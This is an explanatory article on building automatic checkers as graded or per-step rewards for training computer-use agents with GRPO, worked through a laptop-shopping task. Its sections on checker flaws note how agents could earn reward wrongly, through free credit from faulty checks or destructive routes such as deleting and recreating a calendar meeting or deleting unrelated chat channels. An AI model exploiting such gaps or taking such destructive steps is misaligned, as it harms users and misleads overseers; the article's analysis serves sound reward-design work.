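# Automatic checkers as dense rewards for training computer-use agents

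## Computer-use agents and the problem of rare success

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating ordinary software roughly as a person would. The agent receives a picture of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking, scrolling or typing a line of text, and receives a new picture. It repeats this until it ends the attempt or reaches a step limit. One complete attempt is called an episode, or rollout. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions in attempts with higher rewards more likely.

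Training runs involve far too many attempts for people to watch them all, so rewards often come from a checker, a program that reads the software's own data after each attempt (its files, databases and settings) and tests whether the task's requirements are met. The simplest checkers report only success or failure. Most tasks have several requirements, though, so a checker can also report how many the agent has met, and developers can use that count to reward partial progress. Such rewards are called "dense". They appeal to developers mainly because training is difficult when agents rarely succeed.

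### What the agent can and cannot see

Researchers also call these systems GUI agents, after the graphical user interface they operate. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, defines them as systems that take in the screen visually and simulate a mouse and keyboard. Some agents, such as the one in *HybridCUA* (2026), can also run shell commands. After each action, that agent receives a screenshot and any text that the last command printed. It still sees only part of the full program state, which includes application memory, hidden parts of web pages, files, databases and network connections. Much of that state never appears on a screen.

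Two devices can therefore show the same screen and be in different states. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) documents this with 800 verified pairs from real Android apps. Within each pair, the screen and the next action are identical, but the results differ because earlier actions left the devices in different states. For example, a file may be in another folder, a timer may be closer to its deadline, or the clipboard may hold other text, so that pasting gives a different result. The benchmark tests models that predict the next screen, but the same ambiguity affects anyone who judges from a screenshot whether a task is done. A spreadsheet, for instance, can look the same before and after saving. Many success conditions are similarly invisible on screen, as Wei, Ma and colleagues point out in *OpenComputer* (2026), a framework that generates desktop tasks together with their checkers.

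### A task, a starting state and a checker

Each of the 32,112 tasks in the *CUA-Gym* dataset (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines a plain-language instruction with two other things needed for training: a starting state that software can reproduce, and a reward function that scores the resulting state from 0 to 1. The checker serves as the reward function.

Training requires a reproducible starting state because the method described below compares several attempts at the same task. The comparison is fair only if every attempt begins with the same files, the same inbox and the same goods in stock. Live websites are poorly suited to this because their contents change from day to day and developers cannot reset them or inspect the data they store. They also require logins and limit how often a program may visit. Much training therefore takes place on imitation websites and in virtual machines.

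A shopping task will serve as the example throughout: "buy a laptop under $500 and ship it to the office". It extends a task from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniteWeb*, a system that generates whole websites for agents to practise on. The starting state is a shop with a stocked catalogue, an empty basket and a customer account whose default address is the customer's home. After the attempt, the checker reads the shop's order records and makes four checks:

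- the order is for a laptop;
- its price is under $500;
- the agent placed the order and did not leave it in the basket;
- the delivery address is the office.

None of these depends on how the agent arrives at the order. The agent can use the search box or browse by category, and it can compare ten models or take the first one that fits. The checker will return the same result as long as the final order is the same.

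### From benchmark graders to training rewards

Web tasks with automatic rewards go back at least to MiniWoB++, a set of miniature web pages on which an agent ticks boxes or fills in forms. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) introduced it. According to *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025), the reward is positive only when the agent completes the whole task. Rare success was already the obstacle in 2018, and the 2018 paper addressed it by narrowing the search. A crude policy, restricted to simple workflows, sometimes earned a reward, and a neural network then learned from those episodes. On average, this beat imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning by 42 percentage points.

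Two benchmarks from 2024 extended automatic checking to real software. *AndroidWorld* (2024) has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, and each task comes with code that sets up the device, checks its system state for success and cleans up afterwards. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks for desktop computers, each with a custom checking script. Xie, Zhang and colleagues, who created it, objected to an older style of grading that assumes one correct solution per task and so marks other correct solutions as wrong.

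That objection also applies to training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, trained the same small model twice on simulated phone apps. The agent could reach the goal by any route in both runs, but one run rewarded every successful route and the other rewarded only a single reference route per task. The untrained model succeeded on 38.71% of test episodes. Training raised that to 51.61% when every successful route was rewarded, but only to 41.08% when just the reference route was.

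When OSWorld was released, the best model completed 12.24% of its tasks, compared with 72.36% for people, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page. The lab released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. As of August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on this version, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results.

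Developers have also used the same kind of grader to provide rewards for training. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the OSWorld desktop so that thousands of copies could run in parallel, attached checking functions to its own training tasks, and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its 9-billion-parameter model reached 48.9% on the original OSWorld. A correct final score is enough for a benchmark, but training requires scores that differ from one attempt to the next, which an agent that nearly always fails does not produce.

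### Why rare success stalls training

The method behind much of this work is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The agent makes a group of attempts at one task, often eight, and the method scores each attempt against the others in its group. The score is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that they never divide by zero.)

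An unusual result in a group carries a lot of weight, whether it is a success or a failure. In one group from the phone-app experiment, the agent tried eight times to delete an alarm and succeeded seven times. Wang and colleagues report an advantage of +0.354 for each success, and the formula then gives −2.475 for the one failure. The single-route reward counted only one of the same eight attempts as a success, so that attempt received +2.475 and the other seven received −0.354 each, although six of them had deleted the alarm.

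Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every advantage is 0. The group contributes nothing to the update, even though the attempts used computer time. If the agent succeeds with probability p and makes G independent attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) works through this calculation for agents that handle files from a terminal, but it holds for any task with a success-or-failure reward. With groups of eight, 66% of groups are wasted when p is 5%, and 92% when p is 1%.

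The binomial formula gives the rest of the distribution:

| Chance of success per attempt | No success in 8 | Exactly 1 success | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| 1% | 92% | 7% | under 1% |

The middle column is only somewhat better than nothing. The single success receives +2.475, and each of the seven failures receives −0.354. An attempt that bought the right laptop but sent it to the wrong address therefore gets the same value as one that never found the shop's search box.

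Success rates can be this low when the models that academic groups typically train attempt fresh tasks, even though a leading model scores 86% on OSWorld-Verified. Wei and colleagues tested three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on their 1,000 desktop tasks, and the models fully solved between 5.7% and 10.9% of them. If every task were equally hard, a model with a 5.7% success rate would fail all eight attempts in 63% of groups, and those groups would be useless for training. Differences in difficulty make this worse. In the extreme case, a model always solves 5.7% of the tasks and never solves the others, so every group is useless, because eight successes provide no more training signal than eight failures.

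Stronger models have the same problem on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent tested in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. Steel's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard has since listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but the two scores can't be compared directly because the leaderboard uses modified tasks and grading.

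One option is to make more attempts, but at a 1% success rate it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. EvoCUA-8B, one of the small models tested by Wei and colleagues, averaged 67 steps per task at 9.7 seconds a step, or about eleven minutes an attempt, so 69 attempts would use more than twelve hours of machine time on a single task. Another option is to discard the all-failure groups and train on what remains, which loses little data when such groups are uncommon. Hu and colleagues note that on long tasks this means throwing away most of the batch, and that the loss is greatest at the start of training, when the agent is weakest.

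Failed attempts contain information that a success-or-failure reward discards. The three small models that solved 5.7% to 10.9% of the OpenComputer tasks still passed, on average, 28% to 38% of the checks on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of the workflows, but its partial score across all of them was 54.8%.

### Two meanings of "dense"

A sparse reward is a single success-or-failure number at the end of the episode. Researchers call a reward dense if it improves on this in either of two quite different ways, and they don't always make clear which one they mean.

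A reward can be graded, meaning it has more possible values. Suppose eight attempts at the laptop task all fail. One bought a $479 laptop but left the home address in place, so it passes three of the four checks. Two bought a $620 laptop and also left the home address, so they pass two. The other five ordered nothing and pass none. A sparse reward gives all eight attempts 0, which wastes the group. If the reward is instead the share of checks passed (one scoring rule among several), the group becomes usable, with advantages of about +1.70 for the first attempt, +0.90 for each of the two that overspent, and −0.70 for each of the rest.

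The same example also shows a drawback. An attempt that went $120 over the limit and shipped to the wrong place now has a positive advantage, so training makes that behaviour more likely. The formula also divides by the group's spread, which removes the absolute size of the reward. If one attempt in eight passes a single check and the others pass none, that attempt receives +2.475, the same as a lone complete success. GRPO's advantage therefore doesn't reflect how far the best attempt in a group is from finishing the job.

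A reward can also be per-step, arriving during the episode when the agent makes progress. For example, a checker that ran after every action could reward the agent as soon as it selected the office address at checkout. With only one reward at the end, GRPO normally assigns the same advantage to every action in the attempt, including both the click that chose a suitable laptop and the click that skipped past the address form. Per-step rewards make it possible to credit those clicks differently.

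A reward can be graded without being per-step, or per-step without being graded. Zhang and colleagues use "dense reward signals" to mean partial credit, which is a graded reward. In Hu and colleagues' terminal tasks, a dense reward is one that a program computes after every turn, and it is also graded. In Lai and colleagues' training runs, every correctly formatted action in a successful attempt earns 1 and every action in a failed attempt earns 0. This is not a per-step reward in the same sense, because each action's number depends on how the episode ended. A task on which every attempt fails still produces no update.

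## How a checker reads the state of a program

A checker can only reward what it can find in the program's data, and the screen often doesn't show enough. Suppose a task asks for a total in a spreadsheet, and cell B7 shows 1,240. The agent may have entered a formula that adds up the column, or it may have typed the number. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why its agent works mostly through code and only occasionally through the screen. A few lines of Python can open the workbook and read B7, returning "=SUM(B2:B6)" if the agent entered the formula or 1240 if it typed the number.

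A better vision model wouldn't settle it, because the missing information never reached the screen. (Clicking on the cell would reveal the formula, but a judge that works from finished screenshots can't click.)

Checkers therefore read the data directly. The method depends mostly on whether developers use real software, which was not designed for checkers to read, or imitation software they wrote themselves.

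### Real desktop software

In OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues provide a Python module for each of 33 Linux applications, including Firefox, Blender and LibreOffice. The modules run inside the same virtual machine as the agent's desktop and offer an average of 17.7 commands, or endpoints, per application. Some endpoints return data and others test a condition. All produce JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

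No single route works for every application, so each endpoint uses whichever is most reliable for the data it needs:

| Route | What a checker can read | Live or saved |
|---|---|---|
| Browser debugging protocol | Open tabs and page contents, through the connection that developer tools use | Live |
| D-Bus, the message system of Linux desktops | Whatever an application makes available there, such as the track playing in a media player | Live |
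| UNO, LibreOffice's programming interface | The open document, including unsaved edits | Live |
| Accessibility data | Labels, buttons and values that applications provide for screen readers | Live |
| SQLite databases in the user's profile | Bookmarks, browsing history, the contents of a library | Saved |
| Saved files | Documents, musical scores, 3D scenes | Saved |

The endpoints also cover preferences, plugins and metadata, so the checks can be exact. In one task, the agent has to create three nested collections in Zotero, a reference manager. The checker tests that all three exist, that "Vision" is directly under "Papers", and that "Object Detection" is directly under "Vision". In another task, the agent is supposed to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but types both into the first. The result looks almost right in a screenshot, but the workbook data shows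 that the second cell is empty.

The difficulty is knowing where an application keeps its data. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, an agent had to import three photos into darktable, a photo editor, then tag and rate them. It did everything correctly, but four of the ten checks failed. The checker looked for the tags in the database library.db, but the current version of darktable stores them in data.db and uses library.db only to link them to images. The query failed with a missing-table error, and the checker recorded the tags as missing. The corrected checker combines the two databases. In training, the original version would have lowered the reward for correct work.

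Checkers can also misread saved files. CUA-Gym (Wang et al.) includes a list of "bitter lessons" for the coding agents that write its spreadsheet checkers. Many concern openpyxl, a Python library for reading workbooks. By default, openpyxl returns a cell's formula, not its result. An optional setting returns the result that Calc or Excel last stored instead of the formula, but there may be no stored result if neither program has ever opened the file. One OpenComputer task requires a cell to contain an IF formula and show the right commission rate, so a checker that used openpyxl would have to load the file twice. The list also covers merged cells, where only the top-left cell holds data, and theme colours, for which openpyxl may return no colour value.

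These ways of reading a program's state also depend on the operating system. The OpenComputer project page lists versions for other platforms as in progress, and Wei and colleagues plan to use Microsoft's UI Automation on Windows, accessibility and AppleScript interfaces on macOS, and Android's debugging tools on phones.

### Unsaved work and the wrong copy

An agent can make all the right edits and then stop without saving. A checker that reads the open document through UNO will find the edits, while one that reads the file on disk won't. In applications where this matters, OpenComputer attempts a save after the agent stops, before running the checks.

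An agent that misses one keystroke therefore doesn't lose credit for good work. The drawback is that some tasks explicitly require the agent to save. The commission task is one of them, and "the workbook is saved" is among its checks. If the automatic save succeeds, that check passes whether or not the agent saved the workbook.

A checker can also read the wrong saved copy. Yang and colleagues describe a calendar task with 14 events to import. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar application's own store contained only eight. A checker that read the Downloads file would have passed the attempt, even though six events were missing from the calendar.

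Besides access to the right data, a checker needs expected values to compare it with. Yang and colleagues have a separate model inspect the saved result before their agent may finish. This model can read the files and databases but isn't given the expected values. It caught missing and unsaved output but accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, because it couldn't derive the correct values independently. A training checker normally has those values from the start, such as the $500 limit and the office address in the laptop task.

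### Imitation web applications

Reading state is much easier when developers build the application themselves. CUA-Gym-Hub is a collection of more than 90 web applications that imitate products such as Gmail, Jira and Amazon. They all share one interface for reading and changing their data over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages.

For the laptop task, the training system would first generate a random session identifier. It would then send the shop its starting state, a step called state injection. The agent opens the shop under that identifier and works normally. Afterwards, the checker makes a single request and receives the starting state, the current state and a list of the differences. If the agent bought a suitable laptop but forgot to change the address, the list might include this entry:

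```
orders:
    old: []
    new: [ { item: "laptop-17", price: 479, ship_to: "home" } ]
```

Because the starting state is only data, the same imitation mail program can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. The session identifier keeps attempts separate, so all eight attempts in a GRPO group can use the same running copy of the shop without seeing each other's baskets or orders. But attempts that omit the identifier can interfere with each other, because any request without one uses a shared default state, according to the documentation for xlang-ai's *CUA-Gym-Hub*, the project's code repository.

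According to the CUA-Gym paper, a reset deletes the session's data and reloads the application's default contents, but according to the repository's documentation, it restores the state that the training system injected. If the paper is right, developers would have to inject the laptop task's catalogue again after every reset, so anyone using these applications should test which behaviour they get.

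The comparison of states goes through nested data field by field, but a change at any position in a list marks the whole list as changed. Re-sorting a list therefore produces a difference, so a checker shouldn't assume that every difference is progress. The comparison ignores certain fields, such as the time at which the user last viewed an item, because otherwise just viewing an item would count as a change.

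As in the laptop task, the agent's route doesn't matter. In the imitation of Salesforce, a system for managing customers, turning a sales lead into an opportunity involves forms with about 25 fields, and the checker tests the values in those fields. Wei and colleagues' checks on real software don't require particular clicks either, so they could compare agents that click with an agent that types commands, on 343 tasks in 14 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of the tasks through the screen and 67.2% from the command line.

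### Recording steps as they happen

Some steps don't change any state that a checker can read. If an agent searches for laptops and opens a product page, the shop's orders, basket and addresses stay the same. Developers who want to reward those steps need the shop to record them.

InfiniteWeb does this in the websites it generates, which keep their data in localStorage, a small store inside the browser. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variable there. Existing variables hold data the site needs anyway, such as the basket's contents or the user's preferences. Instrumentation variables are extra entries that only record that a step occurred. A task that involves searching for something and buying it might have four: search submitted, product viewed, item added to basket and checkout completed.

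The records come from lines that a language model adds to the site's functions. For example, a line in the search function might set "task1_searchCompleted" after a successful search. The added code must not change what the function does, and an error in it must not break the site. The model also has instructions to add a record only when the existing data can't show whether the agent completed the task.

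These lines are in the functions that every page of an InfiniteWeb site shares, not attached to particular buttons. A record inside the "add to basket" function therefore covers both the button on the product page and the one in the search results, so the agent still has some freedom in how it completes the task.

### A checker for the laptop task

The following pseudocode combines both kinds of variable. The first part shows the lines added to the shop, and the second runs after the episode.

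```
# Added to the shop's own functions
search(words):      ...  record("search_submitted")
open_product(id):   ...  record("product_viewed")
add_to_basket(id):  ...  record("item_added")
check_out():        ...  record("checkout_completed")

# Run after the episode
check_laptop_task(start, end, records):
    new_orders = orders in end that are not in start
    if new_orders contains exactly one order:
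        order = that order
    else:
        order = none

    state_checks = [
        order exists and order.category == "laptop",
        order exists and order.price < 500,
        order exists and order.status == "placed",
        order exists and order.address == office_address
    ]

    event_checks = [
        "search_submitted"   in records,
        "product_viewed"     in records,
        "item_added"         in records,
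        "checkout_completed" in records
    ]

    return state_checks, event_checks
```

The code requires exactly one new order because looser tests could pass by accident. An agent might order a $479 laptop for delivery to the customer's home and a $620 laptop for delivery to the office. If each check passed whenever any order met its requirement, all four would pass, although neither order is what the customer wanted.

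Leaving out tests like the repeated "order exists" causes errors. Zhang and colleagues print a checker for a restaurant website where the agent has to subscribe to a newsletter. Its third check compares two subscription numbers, one from a record of the attempt and one from a record of the confirmation. Before the agent has done anything, neither record exists, so both numbers are undefined. JavaScript treats two undefined values as equal, so the check passes. As printed, the code would give partial credit to an agent that never used the site.

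### What changes back and what doesn't

The two groups of checks behave differently over the course of an episode. A state check describes how things are now, so it can become true and later become false again. An event record describes something that happened, and it stays true once the site has set it. Here is an attempt in which the agent changes its mind:

| Agent's action | State check: basket holds a laptop under $500 | Event record: item added |
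|---|---|---|
| Opens the shop | False | False |
| Adds a $479 laptop | True | True |
| Removes it | False | True |
| Adds a $620 laptop | False | True |
| Places the order | False | True |

At the end, the event record still shows that the agent added an item, but not that it bought the wrong laptop. More detailed records can help. The newsletter checker's record of the attempt includes the email address, the options the agent chose and the number of the resulting subscription. The checker can look up that subscription in the site's data and see whether it matches.

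State checks can also become false when the agent does everything right. In most shops, placing an order empties the basket, so a check on the basket would then fail. The pseudocode therefore reads the orders instead of the basket.

The two kinds overlap somewhat, because an event record is also stored data. Some applications keep histories for their own purposes. If the shop retains cancelled orders, for instance, a checker can detect a cancelled purchase from the final state alone. If an application keeps no such history, developers have to add one, which generally requires its source code. They have the code for a generated website, but rarely for commercial desktop software.

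### What each kind of check misses

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CUA-Gym's checkers can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. For example, one agent might change the time of a meeting in a calendar, while another deletes the meeting and creates an identical one at the new time. If the stored data ends up the same, both get full marks, so training doesn't favor the first approach. Deleting the meeting does no harm in an imitation calendar, but in a real one it might send a cancellation to everyone invited.

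A final-state check can detect lasting damage if somebody writes it to do so. The sample checker in the CUA-Gym paper tests only for the changes that the task requires, so an agent could rename the right channel in a chat application and delete three others without losing any reward. The deletions would appear in the list of differences, so a stricter checker could reject any change outside the task. Some OpenComputer checks already work this way. One task in MuseScore, a program for writing music, requires four staccato notes in the last bar, and the checker tests that the whole score contains exactly four.

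Event records have nearly the opposite weakness. They record the agent's route, so a checker that uses them can penalise an agent for taking a good one. In the laptop task, an agent can find a suitable machine by browsing the laptop category instead of using the search box. If it then places the right order, all four state checks pass, but "search_submitted" remains false.

GRPO can turn that small deduction into a large penalty. Suppose all eight attempts in a group buy the right laptop and send it to the office, four after using the search box and four after browsing. If the reward is the share of the eight checks passed, the first four receive 1 and the others receive 0.875. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of about +0.94 and −0.94, so training pushes the agent away from browsing even though every attempt succeeded.

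In the phone-app experiment, the agent improved far less when only a single reference route earned a reward, which suggests that this kind of penalty can hurt training. The penalty there was harsher than the one for a missing search record, because other routes earned nothing. Still, the result is a good reason to let state checks decide whether the agent succeeded, and to record only steps that every sensible route includes. In the laptop task, that means recording checkout but not searches.

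## Turning many checks into one score

The checker for the laptop task returns a list of passes and failures, but GRPO requires one number for each attempt, so developers have to choose a rule for combining the results. Their choice can affect which behaviour training makes more likely, because two reasonable rules can rank the same two failed attempts differently.

### The fraction of checks passed

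The simplest rule gives every check the same weight:

R = checks passed / total checks

Wei and colleagues score OpenComputer tasks this way, with an average of 6.9 checks per task. They also report how often each agent passes every check on a task. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how well each agent scored on the tasks it failed.

| Agent | Full success | Average score | Average score on failed tasks |
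|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 76.6% | 34% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 32.3% | 59.4% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 37.0% | 25% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 10.9% | 38.1% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed similar numbers of tasks, but GPT-5.4 got much further on the ones it failed. Average score and number of completed tasks can also rank agents differently. EvoCUA-8B had a slightly higher average score than Gemini 3 Flash, although Gemini completed about 50% more tasks.

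A benchmark can publish both figures. In training, the agent learns only from the reward, so a developer who uses the fraction as the reward is training for a higher average score. Raising that score usually also raises the number of completed tasks, but the two goals are different.

To see what the fraction does inside GRPO, suppose an agent makes four attempts at the laptop task and all of them fail:

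| Attempt | Checks passed | Score | Advantage | Advantage with a binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a $479 laptop, sent to the home | Laptop, price, order placed | 0.75 | +1.61 | 0 |
| Orders a $650 tablet, sent to the home | Order placed | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Chooses a $620 laptop for the home, stops before paying | Laptop | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Orders nothing | None | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |

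(In the third attempt, the shop has stored an order but marked it as unpaid, so the check for a placed order fails.)

The mean score is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is about 0.272, so the first attempt's advantage is (0.75 − 0.3125) / 0.272, or about 1.61. A binary reward would score every attempt 0 and give no training signal, but scoring by the fraction of checks passed ranks the best attempt first and the one that passed none last.

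The two attempts in the middle are harder to compare. One agent bought the wrong product, and the other found the right kind of product but never bought it. They get the same fraction only because each passed one check.

### How the choice of checks changes the ranking

Adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change GRPO's advantages, and neither does multiplying every score by the same positive number. What matters is the relative size of the gaps between attempts, and developers can change those gaps without meaning to. Here are the advantages of the same four attempts under different sets of checks:

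| Checks | $479 laptop, sent home | $650 tablet | $620 laptop, unpaid | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four checks, equal weights | +1.61 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −1.15 |
| Four checks, more weight on laptop and price | +1.53 | −0.72 | +0.24 | −1.04 |
| Two extra checks that repeat "order placed" | +1.43 | +0.39 | −0.65 | −1.17 |
| One extra check: "the basket is empty" | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

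The second row uses weights of 0.4 for the laptop, 0.3 for the price, 0.2 for the address and 0.1 for placing the order. The score is the sum of the weights of the passed checks. This separates the two middle attempts, and the attempt that left the laptop unpaid now has a positive advantage. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer wants the agent to learn first. A developer whose agent finds good products but never checks out might reasonably reverse the weights.

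Adding redundant checks changes the weights, even if the developer doesn't intend it. In the third row, the developer has added two sensible-sounding checks, "the payment went through" and "the shop sent a confirmation". In this shop, both are true whenever the agent places an order. Three of the six checks now reward placing an order, so training reinforces the purchase of a $650 tablet.

The newsletter checker from Zhang and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. Its three checks have weights of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, but the last two use the subscription number from the agent's attempt. If the site fails to record that number, an otherwise successful attempt can lose 0.65 of its score.

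One solution is to assign weights to groups of related checks. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria in categories with fixed weights. Splitting a category into more criteria doesn't increase its share of the score. If the three checks on the order's completion shared a quarter of the laptop score, the tablet purchase would score 0.25 again.

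Checks that are already true at the start cause a different problem when useful work temporarily makes them false. Those that stay true in every attempt are harmless in GRPO. For example, if all four attempts leave the customer's name unchanged, a check for that adds the same credit to each score and cancels out.

"The basket is empty" is a check of this kind. It holds at the start and again after a completed purchase. The agent that put a laptop in the basket but stopped before paying fails this check, so it ties with the agent that did nothing. If the developer also added "no order is awaiting payment", the agent that stopped before paying would score one in six, and the agent that did nothing would score two in six.

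A faulty check can have the same effect. The newsletter checker's third check gives 0.35 to an agent that has done nothing, the same score Zhang and colleagues give to an agent that completes only the subscription attempt.

Running an agent that does nothing will expose free credit like this. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) is a method for generating business tasks together with their checkers. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 Anchor tasks in Odoo, an open-source system for managing orders and manufacturing. The checks can also return "not applicable", and the score leaves those results out of both the number passed and the total. For example, a task with no invoicing policy gives no credit for following one.

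*MBABench-2.0* keeps such criteria but gives them less weight when an agent can meet them mostly by preserving existing material. This seems reasonable for editing tasks, which require leaving the rest of a document intact.

### Counting checks on a fixed scale

The fraction also makes a check worth more in a short task than in a long one. One check is a quarter of the score on a four-check task but only a twentieth on a 20-check task. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, objected to this while training an agent that works from a terminal. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task can take much more work than passing 2 of 4 on an easy one, but both fractions are 0.5. Their reward uses the number of checks passed, P, on a scale that is the same for every task:

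r = P / 20

The two attempts now score 0.5 and 0.1.

This makes sense only if a check represents a similar amount of work in every task. The T1 team gave harder tasks more checks for this reason, but describes the principle as approximate. The assumption is riskier for checkers that weren't designed this way. In the laptop task, finding a suitable product may take a dozen actions and placing the order just one click.

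Larger tasks often have more checks. Rana and Ivanov's easy tasks average about 56 checks and their hard tasks about 123, partly because the checker repeats some tests for each customer's order. But such a count measures the number of orders better than the difficulty of each one.

The value 20 comes from the training data, where it is close to the 90th percentile of checks per task. The median is 4 and the maximum is about 35. The formula has no bonus for finishing, so a complete solution to a typical four-check task earns only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a half-finished 20-check task. A complete solution to the largest task earns about 1.75.

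The T1 team kept the scale fixed because dividing by the highest count in each batch would have let one unusual attempt change the rewards of all the others in that batch.

Switching from fractions to counts would make no difference in GRPO as described here. All the attempts in a group face the same task, so the switch multiplies their scores by the same number and leaves the advantages unchanged. The switch matters for T1, which uses PPO (proximal policy optimization) with one attempt per task in each training step. Training compares the actual reward with a prediction from a second model, called the critic. The T1 team left the rewards unnormalised because rescaling would have removed the differences between tasks that the count is supposed to preserve.

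When the checker's detailed report is missing or unreadable, T1 falls back on the binary result so that a solved task never scores zero. However, the two scores use different scales, so a solved four-check task earns 0.2 with a report and 1 without one. This could affect a noticeable share of the data, since Yang and colleagues found usable reports for only 93% of the tasks they sampled before training.

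An earlier version of T1's reward used the fraction but kept partial credit well below success:

r = max(b, 0.4 × P/T)

Here b is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 otherwise, and T is the total number of checks. Passing three of the laptop task's four checks earns 0.3, and passing all four earns 1.

In a GRPO group where every attempt fails, the factor of 0.4 cancels out and the advantages are the same as with the plain fraction. They differ when the group includes a success. For example, if four attempts pass 4, 3, 1 and 0 checks, the plain fraction gives the near miss an advantage of +0.63, despite its wrong address. The earlier T1 rule gives it −0.13, and only the success has a positive advantage. The T1 rule is probably better for a developer who wants partial credit mainly as a substitute for missing successes.

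### Prerequisites

Weights and counts still score each check independently, although later steps often depend on earlier ones. An agent may compute a total correctly from the wrong data, or complete the checkout correctly for the wrong product. Hu and colleagues deal with this in their terminal tasks by recording which requirements depend on which.

They describe each task as a set of nodes, where a node is a condition that the finished work should meet. Every node has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The score, which they call the potential, takes three steps to compute:

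1. Score each node separately from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's files with the known correct result.
2. Reduce each node's credit to the lowest score among the node itself and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly.
3. Multiply each node's credit by its weight and add up the results.

In symbols, if w is a node's weight and c its credit after the second step:

Φ = Σ w × c

One task asks the agent to build a clean database from six months of messy retail data. The task has nine nodes, including the fact table, which lists individual transactions, and the aggregates calculated from them. For tables, the scorer measures how many of the agent's records are correct and how many of the correct records the agent included. For numbers, it allows a stated margin of error.

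If the fact table scores 0.6 and the aggregates score 1 on their own, the aggregates receive a credit of 0.6. If the fact table is completely wrong, the aggregates receive no credit, even if every figure in them happens to be right.

A developer could apply the same rule to the laptop group by making the price, order and address checks depend on the product being a laptop. The tablet purchase's score then falls from 0.25 to 0, while the unpaid laptop keeps its 0.25. The four advantages become about +1.63 for the $479 laptop, −0.82 for the tablet, 0 for the unpaid laptop and −0.82 for ordering nothing. Adding redundant checks for a completed order would no longer help the tablet purchase, because they would all depend on the failed laptop check.

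Hu and colleagues tested how often their potential distinguishes between failed attempts. They took 12 versions of the retail database task and had both an untrained and a trained 27-billion-parameter model attempt each one eight times. None of the 192 attempts passed, so a binary reward would have made all 24 groups useless. The potential varied within every group. (At least one attempt built the complete database but never submitted it, which the binary reward counts as a failure.)

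The results come from a single type of task, so they don't show how often this would work elsewhere. The scores also clustered at a few levels, such as 0.05, 0.26 and 0.69, because unfinished early work holds back the credit for everything after it. If all eight attempts in a group stop at the same level, the group still provides no signal.

Each prerequisite must also be something the task actually requires. Suppose a developer gives credit for shipping the order to the office only if the office is in the customer's saved addresses. An agent that types the office address at checkout would then lose credit for a correct delivery. An unnecessary prerequisite favours one solution over another even though the potential depends only on the state of the work, not on the order of the steps.

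Since the potential can be computed from any state, developers can also compute it after every action and pay for the changes.

### Gates and caps

Some failures should cancel credit even for work that doesn't depend on them. A gate is a check that sets the whole score to zero if it fails. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, marks certain criteria as mandatory. In its single-turn tasks, the code subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and raises any negative result to zero. The other criteria add up to at most 1, so one mandatory failure removes all credit.

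A machining task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, shows why a developer might want this. The agent prepares instructions for a milling machine, and the checker compares the shape of the simulated part with a reference:

score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2 mm)

A part with 80% of its surface within 0.3 mm and all of it within 2 mm would score 0.86. But the checker awards this only if the machine's tool avoids collisions and doesn't gouge the part. Without this condition, instructions that crash the machine could earn a high score for producing nearly the right shape.

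How much reward a gate removes depends on how often the agent fails it. In the laptop group, making the product category a gate would remove credit from the tablet purchase and leave the two laptop attempts unchanged. Making the office address a gate would set all four scores to zero, because none of the attempts got it right, and the group would be useless for training again. Shipping a laptop to the wrong place may well be unacceptable in practice, but with this gate, an agent that never gets the address right would get no reward for learning to find the laptop.

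If every check is a gate, the reward is binary. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), a paper on building tasks that require specialist knowledge, multiplies the pass-or-fail results, so one failure makes the reward zero. The paper acknowledges that the reward becomes "exponentially sparse" as checks are added. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of passing each check, it passes all of them 21% of the time when there are seven and about 1% of the time when there are 20.

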